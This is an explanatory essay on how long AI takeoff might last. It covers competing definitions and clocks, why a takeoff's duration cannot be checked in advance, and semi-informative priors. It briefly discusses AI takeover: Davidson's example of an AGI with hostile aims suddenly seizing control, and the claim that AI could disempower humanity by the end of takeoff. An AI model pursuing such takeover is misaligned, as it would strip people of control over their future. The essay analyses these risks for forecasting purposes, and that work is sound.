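# Forecasting how long AI takeoff will last, and why the duration cannot be measured in advance

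## What is being forecast: the time from human-level to transformative AI

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to transforming the world. Forecasts of its length range from months to decades. No takeoff has finished yet, so forecasters have no past cases to average. They also do not all define the period in the same way.

The length of takeoff matters mainly because it limits how long people have to react. Tom Davidson, who studied the question at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), gives the reasons in his full *Takeoff speeds report*. In a fast takeoff, there is less time between the first clear evidence of danger and the point of no return. Safety researchers also get less time with systems that resemble the dangerous ones but cannot yet do great harm. Progress has less time to spread, so a single company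 or country is more likely to end up far ahead of everyone else.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI, means AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human professional, at no greater cost. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, counts as a cognitive task any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely or that the human brain does. This includes nearly all office work and much manual work. A plumber's cognitive tasks, for example, include looking at a leak, listening to the pipes and deciding what to do next, but not turning the wrench. Davidson leaves cost out of his own definition because he expects AGI to meet that condition anyway. By his calculation, about $10 an hour already rents enough chips to match a standard estimate of the brain's computing speed. He also allows AGI to be a collection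 of narrow systems that together cover all the tasks.

Superintelligence is AI that greatly surpasses the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term with his 2014 book of that name. Transformative AI, unlike the other two terms, is defined by the AI's effects on the world, and it is the most problematic of the three.

### A duration and a date

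Suppose two forecasters both expect AGI in 2030, but one thinks AI will have transformed the world by 2032 and the other by 2050. Their estimates of the time from AGI to transformation differ tenfold, at two years and twenty. Asking them only when AGI will arrive would not reveal this disagreement.

Ajeya Cotra, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, observes that even people who worry little about AI now often expect AGI within five or ten years. She suspects that many of them expect AGI very early but a very slow transformation of the physical world. To compare views, she supposes that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and spacecraft. She then asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would make in each calendar year. People with the classic fast view expect AI to improve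 itself for some months and then produce, within months or even days, technology that would have taken humans centuries. People with the "slow takeoff" view expect the same change to take years, because AI must also automate the physical side of its own production. She thinks most sceptics expect research to go modestly faster, or merely not to stagnate.

Many policy decisions depend on the answer. The first country to reach AGI can probably impose its will on the rest if a six-month lead in AI turns into a lead of centuries in weapons, but probably not if it turns into a lead of a year or so.

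A forecaster cannot treat the arrival date of AGI and the length of takeoff as independent. Davidson points out that, for a given difficulty of building AGI, a faster takeoff puts AGI later, since the weaker systems that come before it do less to speed up research. Cotra, by contrast, expects people who predict a slower takeoff to tend to predict later AGI. Both can be right, because Davidson holds the difficulty of AGI fixed, while forecasters who differ about takeoff usually differ about the difficulty too.

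Davidson's two reports are easy to confuse. His 2021 report on semi-informative priors forecasts when AGI will arrive, while his 2023 report chiefly forecasts how long takeoff will last.

### Why transformative AI can come before AGI

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave two definitions of transformative AI when Open Philanthropy was about to make AI risk a priority. The first, which he offered as a rough concept, covers any AI that brings about a transition as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution, or more so. He thought this left a great deal to judgment, and so he added a more detailed version, which an AI technology meets if it fits at least one of these descriptions:

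- AI systems that could do, without human help, everything human scientists do in developing some other technology, where people eventually credit that technology as the main driver of a transition on this scale.
- AI systems that could do, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or more than half of all wages, or both.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or another technology centred on AI that is advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition itself.

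Neither definition strictly implies the other, though Karnofsky thought that whatever met the second would quite likely meet the first. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, reports that most people who encountered the definition underestimated the scale of change Karnofsky had in mind, perhaps because of loose talk about a "fourth industrial revolution". Muehlhauser's charts of six measures of human well-being and empowerment over recorded history show that the change after the original industrial revolution was far larger than the effects of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and both world wars.

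Other writers use the term for much smaller changes. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*, found that some authors applied it to changes on the scale of electricity, and others to effects that AI was already having. They proposed using "transformative" for AI that matches a single general-purpose technology, such as electricity or the combustion engine, and "radically transformative" for change on the scale of the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Their "radically transformative AI" is therefore Karnofsky's "transformative AI", and a reader who confuses the two usages can misjudge how much change marks the end of takeoff.

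Karnofsky meant "transformative AI" to be, for the most part, a less restrictive term than AGI or superintelligence. AI systems that could read the scientific literature, propose hypotheses and design experiments well enough to speed up technology as much as the industrial revolution did, but couldn't run a shop or teach a class, would be transformative without being AGI. If AGI followed three years later, the time from human-level to transformative AI would be minus three years.

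Karnofsky also thought that any AGI would probably meet the detailed definition of transformative AI, since AI that can do what humans do can do the work that earns most wages. If so, transformative AI in this sense arrives before AGI or together with it, so the interval from AGI to transformative AI is negative or zero.

The time from human-level to transformative AI is greater than zero only if it ends at the transition itself, rather than at the arrival of the AI that sets it off. Open Philanthropy distinguished the two when it forecast at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. Muehlhauser explains in a note that the organisation did not necessarily expect the world to have felt an impact of that size by then, only that AI might have made it more or less certain to come. The impact itself could come decades after that AI.

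### Where to start the clock and where to stop it

A forecaster therefore has to choose two end points and state them. Matthew Barnett's *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* catalogues widely varying definitions, some of which do not concern time at all. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued for a "hard" takeoff, in which a single system would quickly outstrip the world's ability to control it. The economist Robin Hanson was labelled "slow" because he rejected that claim, although he thought machine intelligence could make the world economy double every few months.

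Bostrom's interval, the oldest of those in common use, runs from human level to superintelligence. It starts at what he calls the human baseline, which is the effective intellectual ability of a representative adult who has the information sources and technical aids now available in developed countries (quoted by Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias). It includes the "crossover", after which the system does most of the work of improving itself. It ends at strong superintelligence, "a level of intelligence vastly greater than contemporary humanity's combined intellectual wherewithal". Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes, hours or days.

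This choice isolates the period in which AI could drive its own improvement, and Bostrom tied his categories to whether governments and other institutions would have time to respond. But the end points are hard to define. The research group AI Impacts says the criteria for whether a takeoff has occurred are generally ambiguous, and Cotra calls both AGI and superintelligence "very slippery". The researcher Tobias Baumann, whose objection Barnett records, adds that AI will probably surpass humans in some fields long before others, so there is no single moment when it reaches "human level". He would instead track the share of world economic activity that autonomous AI systems account for.

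The word "superintelligence" can also refer to two very different levels of capability. An AI can far exceed any one person at nearly every task without exceeding all of humanity working together. A forecaster who counts takeoff as complete at the lower level will get a shorter takeoff from the same events.

Davidson measures takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate all of them, which is about where Bostrom's interval starts. He chose this earlier interval because he thinks the larger disagreement is about how long the world will have AI that is short of human ability but already has huge effects.

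In these percentages, Davidson weights each task by the share of all 2020 earnings that people made doing it. If proofreading accounted for one dollar in every two hundred earned, it would count for half a percent. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to do the engineering and rearrange their work so that AI could take over the task, and that they could finish within a year if they made it a priority. "Automate" is stricter than "perform", because it requires enough computing power to run as many copies of the AI as it takes to replace every human at the task. An AI that could write any email would still be far from automating email-writing if the world's chips could run only one copy.

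Davidson admits that starting at 20% is fairly arbitrary. He thinks 5% would be too early, since a few isolated successes such as self-driving cars could account for it. At 50%, AI might already be having a nearly transformative effect, so the forecast would leave out much of the period he wants to measure. He also equates 20% with $10 trillion a year, because world output is about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it pays for labour. He chose the end point because he believes that by then AI could very likely disempower humanity permanently if it wanted to.

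Davidson can calculate with these end points because they fit standard economic models of automation, but they are harder to apply to the real economy. He concedes that nobody can easily measure what share of tasks AI could readily perform, and the economy has no fixed list of tasks, since people keep inventing new ones and AI will add more.

As an alternative, Davidson considers measuring takeoff by the growth rate of the world economy, from 5% a year to 30%. In the full report he ends at 20% instead, by which time he expects people to be struggling to keep up with events. Starting at 5% makes sense because recent growth has been about 3%, and by his figures no single year since 2006 had exceeded 5%, and no five-year average had since 1974. He would exclude any year in which the world was merely recovering from a war or a disaster.

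Measuring takeoff by economic output has the great advantage that statisticians already publish the figures. The drawback is that output could barely change while AI's abilities grow explosively. In the growth model that Davidson uses, even unlimited cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold if physical capital and technology stay the same, because cognitive labour cannot replace physical capital.

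**Christiano's doubling test.** The alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined takeoff speed by growth in world output rather than by end points. He calls a takeoff slow if output doubles over a four-year interval that ends before the first one-year doubling begins, and also doubles over an eight-year interval that ends before the first two-year doubling begins. Otherwise it is fast. Output must grow about 19% a year to double in four years, and 100% to double in one. At the recent rate of 3%, doubling takes more than twenty years, so even a slow takeoff would include faster world economic growth than anyone alive has seen.

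The test uses the ratio between one doubling time and the next. If doublings take 24 years, then 8, then 2, then 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. Davidson can therefore compare a takeoff with history. He finds ratios between 2 and 3 for the four doublings of world output from 1100 to 1913 and below 2 for the five since, while AI Impacts found that a ratio above 4 was plausible around the agricultural revolution. With this test, forecasters also don't need to argue about what counts as human level.

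However, the test gives only a yes or no answer, not a number of years. Barnett notes that it leaves out the case where output never doubles in a single year, which he calls "no takeoff". The test can also misclassify a takeoff, because output can jump even when the technology develops slowly and gradually. The essay *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it does not. If the AI part grows steadily from a tiny base, it hardly shows in total output until it is about to overtake everything else.

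**From automated coding to superintelligence.** The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, measures takeoff from a milestone in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) called the Automated Coder. This is an AI that can replace the entire coding staff of a project to build AGI. More exactly, if it were deployed today, it would be as productive alone as the project's human coders are without any AI, while using no more than 5% of the project's computing power. A later update gave a more concrete version, in which the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

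Their end point is superintelligence, which they try to define in measurable terms. An AI is superintelligent if, at virtually all cognitive tasks, it exceeds the best human by twice the gap in ability between the best human and the median professional. This is a far lower bar than Bostrom's, which compares the AI with all of humanity at once.

The group has largely stopped using the term "AGI" because people define it so differently, and prefers a series of narrower milestones. After the coder comes an AI that makes all human AI researchers obsolete, then one that at least equals the top human experts at virtually everything, and then superintelligence. When the group plots dates for "AGI", it means the AI that equals top experts, a higher standard than Davidson's, which requires only the level of a professional.

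The argument for starting at coding is that once AI writes all the code, AI research may speed up, and the faster research may produce the later milestones. The starting point is also fairly concrete. The endpoint is weaker, because the group's model tracks ability in AI research and, by the group's own account, converts that into general ability only very roughly. The group's recent forecasts also assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it, so the forecast duration could differ from the actual one even if the model were perfect.

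### Capabilities and impact

Some of these measures track what AI can do, and others track what it has done to the world. Davidson calls the first kind of change capabilities takeoff and the second impact takeoff. The intervals used by Bostrom, Davidson and the AI Futures Project concern capabilities, while the growth rates and Christiano's test concern impact. Karnofsky's detailed definition covers both. Most of it depends on what AI systems could do, but part of it depends on which technology people eventually credit with changing the world.

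A fast capabilities takeoff makes a fast impact takeoff more likely, but either can be faster than the other. AI might reach superhuman ability within a year, but its impact will be slow if regulation, safety worries and a shortage of machinery hold back its use and take decades to ease. Impact could instead be faster than capabilities if people adopt each new generation of AI more quickly than the last. In Davidson's extreme example, capabilities improve gradually while regulation keeps AI's economic effect near zero, until an AGI with hostile aims suddenly seizes control.

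AI's impact can also take off at different times in different areas. A lack of factories might stop AGI from speeding up most technology, but whoever controls the AGI could still have a huge military advantage.

Davidson thinks AI's impact is probably the more important thing to forecast, but that its capabilities are more tractable. To forecast impact, he has to forecast capabilities first and then add assumptions about regulation, equipment and the labour of fitting AI into existing work, each of which can be wrong. He therefore trusts his capability forecasts more, though he concedes that they may rest on concepts that exist only in a growth model. *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, raises a sharper objection to capability end points. It argues that people care about AGI for its presumed effects but have to define it by properties of the system,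 and that the link between the two is so loose that people can recognise AGI only in retrospect.

That objection is strongest against someone who wants to declare AGI on the day of its release. It is weaker against a forecaster who distinguishes the two kinds of clock and doesn't claim that one ends when the other does.

### One history on several clocks

An invented timeline illustrates the differences. In January 2030, AI can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks. In July 2031, the leading company's AI takes over all of its coding. By January 2032, AI systems that are still poor at many ordinary jobs can do all the scientific work behind a new way of making materials, which historians will later credit with a second industrial revolution. AGI arrives in January 2033, and superintelligence arrives that July, by the AI Futures Project's measure. Because chips are scarce, companies cannot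 run enough copies to replace people at every cognitive task until January 2034.

The economy lags far behind because governments license AI one industry at a time, and robots and factories take years to build. World growth stays near 3% a year until 2036, when it reaches 5%. It is 20% from 2044 through 2047, just enough to double output in four years, then reaches 30% in 2048 and 100% in 2055.

| Clock starts | Clock stops | Dates | Length |
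|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | Transformative AI, by the detailed 2016 definition | January 2033 to January 2032 | minus 1 year |
| AGI | Superintelligence | January 2033 to July 2033 | 6 months |
| Full automation of coding | Superintelligence | July 2031 to July 2033 | 2 years |
| AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks | AI could readily automate 100% | January 2030 to January 2034 | 4 years |
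| World growth of 5% a year | World growth of 30% a year | 2036 to 2048 | 12 years |
| AGI | World growth at ten times its old rate | 2033 to 2048 | 15 years |
| Christiano's test | | Four-year doubling complete by the end of 2047, first one-year doubling in 2055 | none: the verdict is "slow" |

Every row describes the same events, so forecasts of six months and fifteen years could both be right if they use different start and end points. A forecast duration is uninformative unless those points are given. The second-to-last row comes closest to the everyday idea of takeoff as the time from human-level AI to a transformed world. It counts the world as transformed when growth has risen tenfold, which is Davidson's example of an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution.

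Different changes would also affect different rows. If governments had dropped their licences in 2034, the durations that depend on growth might have been years shorter, but the three that depend on AI's abilities would already have ended. A looser definition of AGI would change other rows. Cotra thinks that people who expect AGI within a year or two often have a milder version of it in mind, and so overstate how long the stretch from there to superintelligence will seem. In this history, a forecaster who counted the coding systems of July 2031 as AGI would report two years to superintelligence instead of six months, while agreeing on every event.

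## What can be observed about a takeoff, and when

A forecast of how long takeoff will last has a definite meaning once the forecaster defines its start and end, but nobody can check it yet, for five reasons. Some apply to every unfinished process and others only to certain definitions or forecasts, so they are not equally serious.

### A clock that is still running, or has not started

The duration of a takeoff cannot be measured until the takeoff ends. Suppose AI reaches the ability level chosen as the starting point in January 2030 and has not reached the end point by July 2032. An observer then knows only that takeoff will last more than two and a half years. Statisticians call such a duration right-censored. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial closes while some patients are still alive, because they know only that those patients survived at least until the trial closed.

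The duration of a takeoff can be measured only after both its start and its end have passed. During the takeoff, we know only that it will last longer than the time since it started. Before it starts, the only lower bound is zero, and some choices of start and end don't guarantee even that. For example, the time from AGI to transformative AI could be negative, because transformative AI could arrive first.

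While a takeoff is under way, the time elapsed since it began is a lower bound on its duration, so it can refute forecasts of a shorter takeoff. In Davidson's 2023 simulation, takeoff lasted less than 0.8 years in a tenth of cases and more than 12.5 years in another tenth. If a year passed after AI reached the starting point without full automation, that would rule out the shortest tenth of cases. A forecast of under six months can be checked within six months of the start. A forecast of more than twenty years can be refuted earlier if takeoff finishes sooner, but it can't be confirmed until twenty years have passed.

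The bound depends on dating the start of takeoff correctly. In 2023 Davidson estimated that AI could probably automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks, because automating 1% would have been worth about $500 billion a year and estimates of the size of the AI market ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion. A rough check like this is enough while AI is far from the 20% mark, but near the mark forecasters can disagree about whether AI has passed it, and therefore about the bound.

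Some takeoffs may never finish, so their duration could never be measured. Davidson's percentiles cover only the simulated futures in which AI can automate every cognitive task by 2100. If progress stopped for good when AI could automate 60% of those tasks, the duration would remain right-censored, meaning that we would know only a lower bound. That outcome would not contradict the forecast, because the forecast does not cover it.

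Good forecasts are usually possible despite right-censoring. Life insurers, for example, can set premiums for people who are still alive because they have records of millions who have died. Right-censoring is a serious obstacle to forecasting how long takeoff will last because there are no records of completed takeoffs.

### One takeoff, with none before it

There have been no earlier takeoffs to sample. Karnofsky counts two comparable transitions in about 10,000 years, the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and argues from them that it would be a mistake to dismiss another as unprecedented. Two cases are enough for that argument, but neither was driven by AI, and two are far too few to show how durations vary.

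Once a takeoff has finished, there will be only one case to test forecasts against. Suppose a forecaster gave a 10% chance to a takeoff of less than a year, and it took eight months. That would not show that the forecaster was wrong, since things with a 10% chance do happen. With a hundred takeoffs, one could check whether about ten were that short.

One outcome could still be strong evidence for one forecast over another. If one forecaster gives a 50% chance to a takeoff of less than three years, another gives 2%, and the takeoff lasts two years, the first assigned that outcome 25 times as much probability. An observer who had trusted them equally should now favour the first by 25 to 1. But the observer would have learned very little about whether the first forecaster's 50% should have been 40% or 70%.

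### Dates that people can assign only later

Some end points of takeoff are defined by their later consequences. One of Karnofsky's descriptions of transformative AI covers systems that could do all the scientific work behind a technology that "ultimately becomes widely credited" with driving a transition. If such systems arrive in 2032 and historians agree in 2060 that the technology drove the transition, takeoff ended in 2032, but nobody could have known it that year. Unlike in right-censoring, the end has already happened, but people cannot yet recognise it.

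Some definitions avoid this problem. Researchers could test Karnofsky's description, which is based on the jobs of 2016, without waiting for historians. But hindsight can matter even for growth in output, which seems not to need it. In two well-documented cases, people dated economic changes late and then changed their minds about them.

The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) keeps the standard chronology of US recessions. A committee of economists dates the start of each recession to the month when economic activity peaked and the end to the month when it reached its lowest point. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* lists how long the committee took to announce each date, and NBER's *US Business Cycle Expansions and Contractions* gives the length of each recession.

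| Recession | Length (months) | Months from start to its announcement | Months from end to its announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to July 1980 | 6 | 5 | 12 |
| July 1981 to November 1982 | 16 | 6 | 8 |
| July 1990 to March 1991 | 8 | 9 | 21 |
| March to November 2001 | 8 | 8 | 20 |
| December 2007 to June 2009 | 18 | 12 | 15 |
| February to April 2020 | 2 | 4 | 15 |

On average, the committee took about seven months to announce a start and fifteen to announce an end. The 1990 and 2020 recessions were already over when it announced that they had started. In four of the six cases, it took longer to announce the end than the recession had lasted.

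NBER's *Business Cycle Dating* explains that the committee delays its announcements until it has enough data to avoid major revisions. Before it dates the end of a recession, it also waits until it is confident that any new decline would count as a separate recession. The policy has worked in that the committee has not changed an announced date since its creation in 1978. Better data would not always have shortened the delay. According to NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement July 19, 2021* (2021), every indicator of employment and production that the committee considered pointed clearly to April 2020 as the end of that year's recession. The committee still took fifteen months to announce that date, and it cited the length and strength of the recovery as the basis for its decision.

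People dating a takeoff would have the same difficulty with an end point such as 30% annual growth, because they would want to rule out a brief spike. They would also have to choose between indicators. The committee dated the end of one recession to June 2009, even though payroll employment kept falling for another eight months. People dating a takeoff would lack some of the committee's advantages, including monthly official statistics and a chronology that goes back to 1854.

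However, a sudden, very large change is easier to recognise. The committee's quickest announcement took four months and followed the collapse of early 2020. A lag of about a year would hardly matter for a twenty-year takeoff, but for a six-month takeoff it could mean that nobody had officially dated the start until after the end.

Estimates of growth during the Industrial Revolution were corrected much more slowly. In 1962 the economic historians Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that British output per person rose by 87% between 1760 and 1831. Nicholas Crafts later put the rise at only 29% (Wrigley 2003, *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution*). Working independently, Harley found in *British Industrialization Before 1841* that industrial output had grown about a third more slowly than the accepted figures implied. *The Industrial Revolution in General Equilibrium* (Harley 2019) reports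 that the revision became part of the consensus despite some initial criticism.

The revision lowered estimates of growth but left estimates of the British economy's size in the mid-nineteenth century about the same, so the economy must have been larger at the outset than historians had thought. Wrigley calculates that Crafts's figures imply that national output in 1760 was about 60% larger than Deane and Cole supposed. Much of what had looked like a sudden rise after 1785 must therefore have happened earlier and more gradually. A historian measuring the length of the same transition would now give a longer answer than in 1962.

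*The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2019) compares old and new estimates of output growth. Estimates from the early 1980s, which relied on Deane and Cole, put output growth at 2.7% a year from 1801 to 1830. The newer estimate for 1800 to 1830 is 1.62%. Output doubles in 26 years at the first rate and in 43 at the second, so a revision this large could change the result of any test that depends on doubling times.

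Crafts traces the overestimate to the unsuitable price index that Deane and Cole used to convert money incomes into real output. Modern statistics are far better, but this kind of error could recur in a takeoff, because price indices are hardest to construct when new goods are rapidly getting cheaper. Harley notes that, relative to other goods, a standard piece of printed calico cost about a fifth as much in the late 1820s as in the early 1780s. AI could make many more prices fall that far, and much faster.

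People living through the Industrial Revolution did not see it as a revolution either. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population tends to outgrow the food supply, just as Britain was beginning to escape that limit. Adam Smith thought Britain was following a path the Netherlands had already taken, and Wrigley thinks Smith was right.

Historians agree that Britain had the most productive economy in the world by 1850, but they disagree about when and how quickly it got there. Britain's case is a better guide to a takeoff lasting decades than to one lasting months, because British output per person grew by well under 1% a year in Crafts's figures, and growth that slow is easy to miss. The start of a long takeoff would probably be the hardest date to identify.

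### When the event affects the people who would check

If AI disempowered humanity, as Davidson thinks it very likely could by the end of takeoff, there might be no one to compare the forecasts with the outcome and learn from the comparison.

This applies only to some outcomes, and if takeoff goes well, future researchers may have much better tools for reconstructing what happened. But the outcomes after which no one can check forecasts may not be typical. Suppose fast and slow takeoffs are equally likely, and people can still check forecasts after half of the fast ones and nine-tenths of the slow ones. Out of 100 possible takeoffs, they would check 25 fast ones and 45 slow ones, so only about 36% of the checked takeoffs would be fast, rather than the true 50%. Forecasters who expect a fast and dangerous takeoff would then be less likely to be proved right in public than those who expect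 a slow one.

Even without a catastrophe, a takeoff could make forecasts hard to check. Checking a forecast over decades requires institutions that last and keep measuring the same thing. The NBER's committee, for example, had the same chair for 46 years. During a takeoff, AI might take over much of the work of statistical agencies, and the jobs and goods they track might disappear. Forecasters can reduce this risk by defining their measures in advance, as Davidson does by weighting tasks by their value in 2020, but somebody must still want to apply those weights later.

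### Forecasts that assume full speed

The AI Futures Project's forecasts are conditional on AI advancing as fast as is technically feasible. In a 2026 update, the group acknowledges that it had not been clear about this before. Its documents implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns with non-technical causes, while some of its forecasters explicitly assumed there would be none. The group chose to assume full speed because it considers such forecasts more informative than estimates of how likely various slowdowns are.

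If governments or companies slow AI down, a takeoff that lasts longer than predicted does not refute a forecast that assumed they wouldn't. Nobody can observe how long the takeoff would have lasted at full speed.

AI is already advancing more slowly than it could. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for AI to improve more slowly. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. The delay may make little practical difference, since the AI Futures Project modelled it as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

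The group wants a far larger slowdown. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues on its behalf for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible while negotiating an international agreement, because making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. If governments followed this advice, the group's forecasts of a full-speed takeoff would never be tested directly.

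This obstacle comes from the way some forecasters state their forecasts. A takeoff that governments slow down still has an actual duration, and a forecaster can predict that duration instead. Doing so requires predicting politics as well as technology, and if the forecast fails, it may be hard to tell which part was wrong.

Conditional forecasts are also open to abuse, because a forecaster can blame almost any delay on some regulation or cautious company. Forecasters can reduce that temptation by stating in advance how much slowing would make the condition fail. Some conditional forecasts can be proved wrong even if a slowdown occurs. If someone forecasts that takeoff will last ten years at full speed, and it lasts two despite a slowdown, the forecast was wrong, because takeoff at full speed should have lasted two years at most.

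### Four classes of quantity

Forecasters of takeoff use many quantities besides the duration, and people can measure some of them much sooner than others.

| When people can measure it | Examples |
|---|---|
| Now | Computing power in the largest training runs; AI companies' revenue; the number of human AI researchers; how much AI speeds up coding |
| During takeoff | Time elapsed since the start; whether research accelerates as AI does more of it; whether human oversight keeps up |
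| Only afterwards | The duration; the peak rate of economic growth; which technology people credit with the transition |
| Never | How long takeoff would have lasted without a slowdown; how much computing power would have been enough to train AGI with the algorithms of 2020 |

Quantities that can be measured now are not necessarily measured well. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen ways to track how far AI has automated AI research and the effects of that automation. It notes that existing data come mainly from benchmarks, which mostly test software engineering and omit work such as choosing which research ideas to pursue. It is also unclear how far benchmark scores translate into real productivity. Outsiders can estimate the number of researchers or the use of computing power from public sources, but only AI companies can readily supply other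 figures, such as how their researchers spend their time or the share of research spending that goes to capital.

Estimates of even a simple quantity can differ widely. Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a kind of work. For coding, the AI Futures Project cites a study by the evaluation group METR that found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, and an internal Anthropic survey from April 2026 in which the average was 4. METR thought its result was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The AI Futures Project suspects that Anthropic's staff overestimate the benefit.

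The indicators that are easiest to measure can be the hardest to connect to takeoff. The group thinks an AI's "time horizon", the length of the coding tasks it can complete, is easier to measure than uplift. But the group does not know what time horizon an AI would need to replace all of a company's coders, or whether any finite one would be enough. It is less uncertain about how much uplift such an AI would provide, so it gives uplift more weight despite the worse measurements.

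During takeoff, people could collect much better evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development. Chan and colleagues recommend reading several indicators together, since none tracks automation perfectly. They would be concerned, for instance, if companies used AI for more of their high-stakes decisions while finding more defects in its research work. Christiano's test could also give a partial answer. Once world output had completed both a four-year and an eight-year doubling, statisticians could rule out a fast takeoff by his definition after waiting at most about two more years to confirm that no faster doubling had begun too early.

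The boundary between the last two classes is less clear than the table suggests, because many definitions refer to what AI could do, which people may never test. Davidson's measure requires that an organisation could hand a task over to AI within a year if it made this a priority. If no organisation does, nobody sees whether it was possible. Karnofsky's definition likewise requires AI that could do scientists' work unaided, though he points out that people might keep working alongside it. Researchers can test what AI could do on a sample of tasks, but they would still have to infer the total from that sample.

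### Unmeasured does not mean meaningless

The 2020 recession lasted two months, and that was already true in May 2020, more than a year before the NBER's committee announced it. Similarly, a takeoff with clear end points would have a length whether or not anyone had worked it out. But if a forecast leaves the end points vague, waiting will not settle how long the takeoff it describes lasted.

Even before a takeoff, people can tell that some estimates of its length are worse than others, because they depend on mistaken assumptions. In its 2026 update, the AI Futures Project corrected one such assumption in its own forecasting model. Developers cannot benefit from many software improvements until they have trained a new AI model with them, and training takes time. Once the forecasters included that time, very fast takeoffs became less likely in their forecast.

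A takeoff's duration can't be measured until it ends, but evidence about what determines it is available earlier. Davidson's model estimates the duration from the speed of AI progress and the size of the gap that progress has to cover. The speed depends on how quickly algorithms improve, chips get cheaper and companies increase spending on training, all of which researchers can study now. The gap is how much harder it is to build AI that can do every cognitive task than AI that can do a fifth of them, and the evidence on that is much weaker.

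Researchers can also look for signs that the speed will change. Chan and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which AI improves the software that produces more capable AI. They say that shortages of computing power and the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work could weaken this loop. If AI did a growing share of research but progress barely accelerated, that would be evidence of such bottlenecks and so of a longer takeoff. Rapid acceleration would suggest a shorter one, though shortages could still appear later.

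Agreement among several indicators can be weaker evidence than it seems. The AI Futures Project used uplift, revenue and time horizon separately to forecast when AI will be able to replace a company's coders, and all three gave similar dates. The forecasters found this somewhat encouraging, but they had chosen the inputs to each method themselves, and they concede that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

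## Setting a starting estimate with semi-informative priors

No AI takeoff has been completed, so a forecaster has no past durations to average and needs another starting estimate, which evidence about algorithms, chips and spending can later revise. Davidson had the same problem in his 2021 report forecasting when AGI will arrive, because nobody had built AGI. He worked from what people know about ambitious research projects in general and from the number of years in which AI researchers had tried and failed.

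The report's arithmetic carries over easily to the length of takeoff, but most of its evidence does not.

### Laplace's rule and its faults

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumed that, before seeing any sunrises, every value of that chance between 0 and 1 was equally likely. The resulting formula, the rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record and takes the share of successes. After three sunrises in three days, the chance of a fourth is 4/5.

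Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, began by applying this rule to AGI. He counted each calendar year as a trial, starting after the 1956 conference at Dartmouth College that most people treat as the beginning of AI research. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 trials and no success, so the chance of success in 2021 was 1/66. If 2021 failed too, the chance for 2022 would be 1/67, and so on. The chance that all sixteen years from 2021 to 2036 would fail is

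65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81,

because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. That is about 80%, which leaves 20% for AGI by 2036.

Davidson thought 20% was too high because the rule starts out too optimistic. By the same rule, the researchers at Dartmouth, with no trials behind them, should have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed that quickly, and a forecaster who starts out so optimistic will still be too optimistic after 64 failures.

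The rule is also sensitive to the length of a trial, which is an arbitrary choice. The chance of AGI in the first decade is 83% if a trial lasts two years and 99% if it lasts a month. Both faults arise because Laplace's rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success, whatever its length.

### Four inputs

Davidson kept the structure of Laplace's rule but let the forecaster choose four inputs that Laplace's rule fixes. He called the result a semi-informative prior because the forecaster chooses these inputs using common sense and broad historical comparisons, but no detailed knowledge of AI.

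The most important input is the first-trial probability, which is the chance of success in the first unit of effort. Laplace's value is 1/2. When Davidson varied each input in turn, changing this one could lower the forecast the most.

The number of virtual successes, named after the imaginary success in Laplace's rule, determines how much the forecaster lowers that initial estimate after failures. If the first-trial probability is 1/100 and a hundred years of effort then fail, the estimated chance for the next year falls to 1/200 with one virtual success, 1/110 with ten, and 1/1100 with a tenth of one. Davidson found that the estimate responded too little to failures with ten and too much with a tenth. He favoured values between a half and one, and used one for most of his calculations.

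The start time is the date from which failures count. Davidson mostly used 1956, but he also tried 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable. One could even argue for 5000 BC, since people have always tried to automate their work. Technology advanced very slowly in ancient times, so an ancient year should count for much less than a modern one. If every year counted equally, the thousands of extra failures would push the forecast close to zero. With Davidson's weighting, the very early start lowered his calendar-year forecast for 2036 only from about 4% to about 3%.

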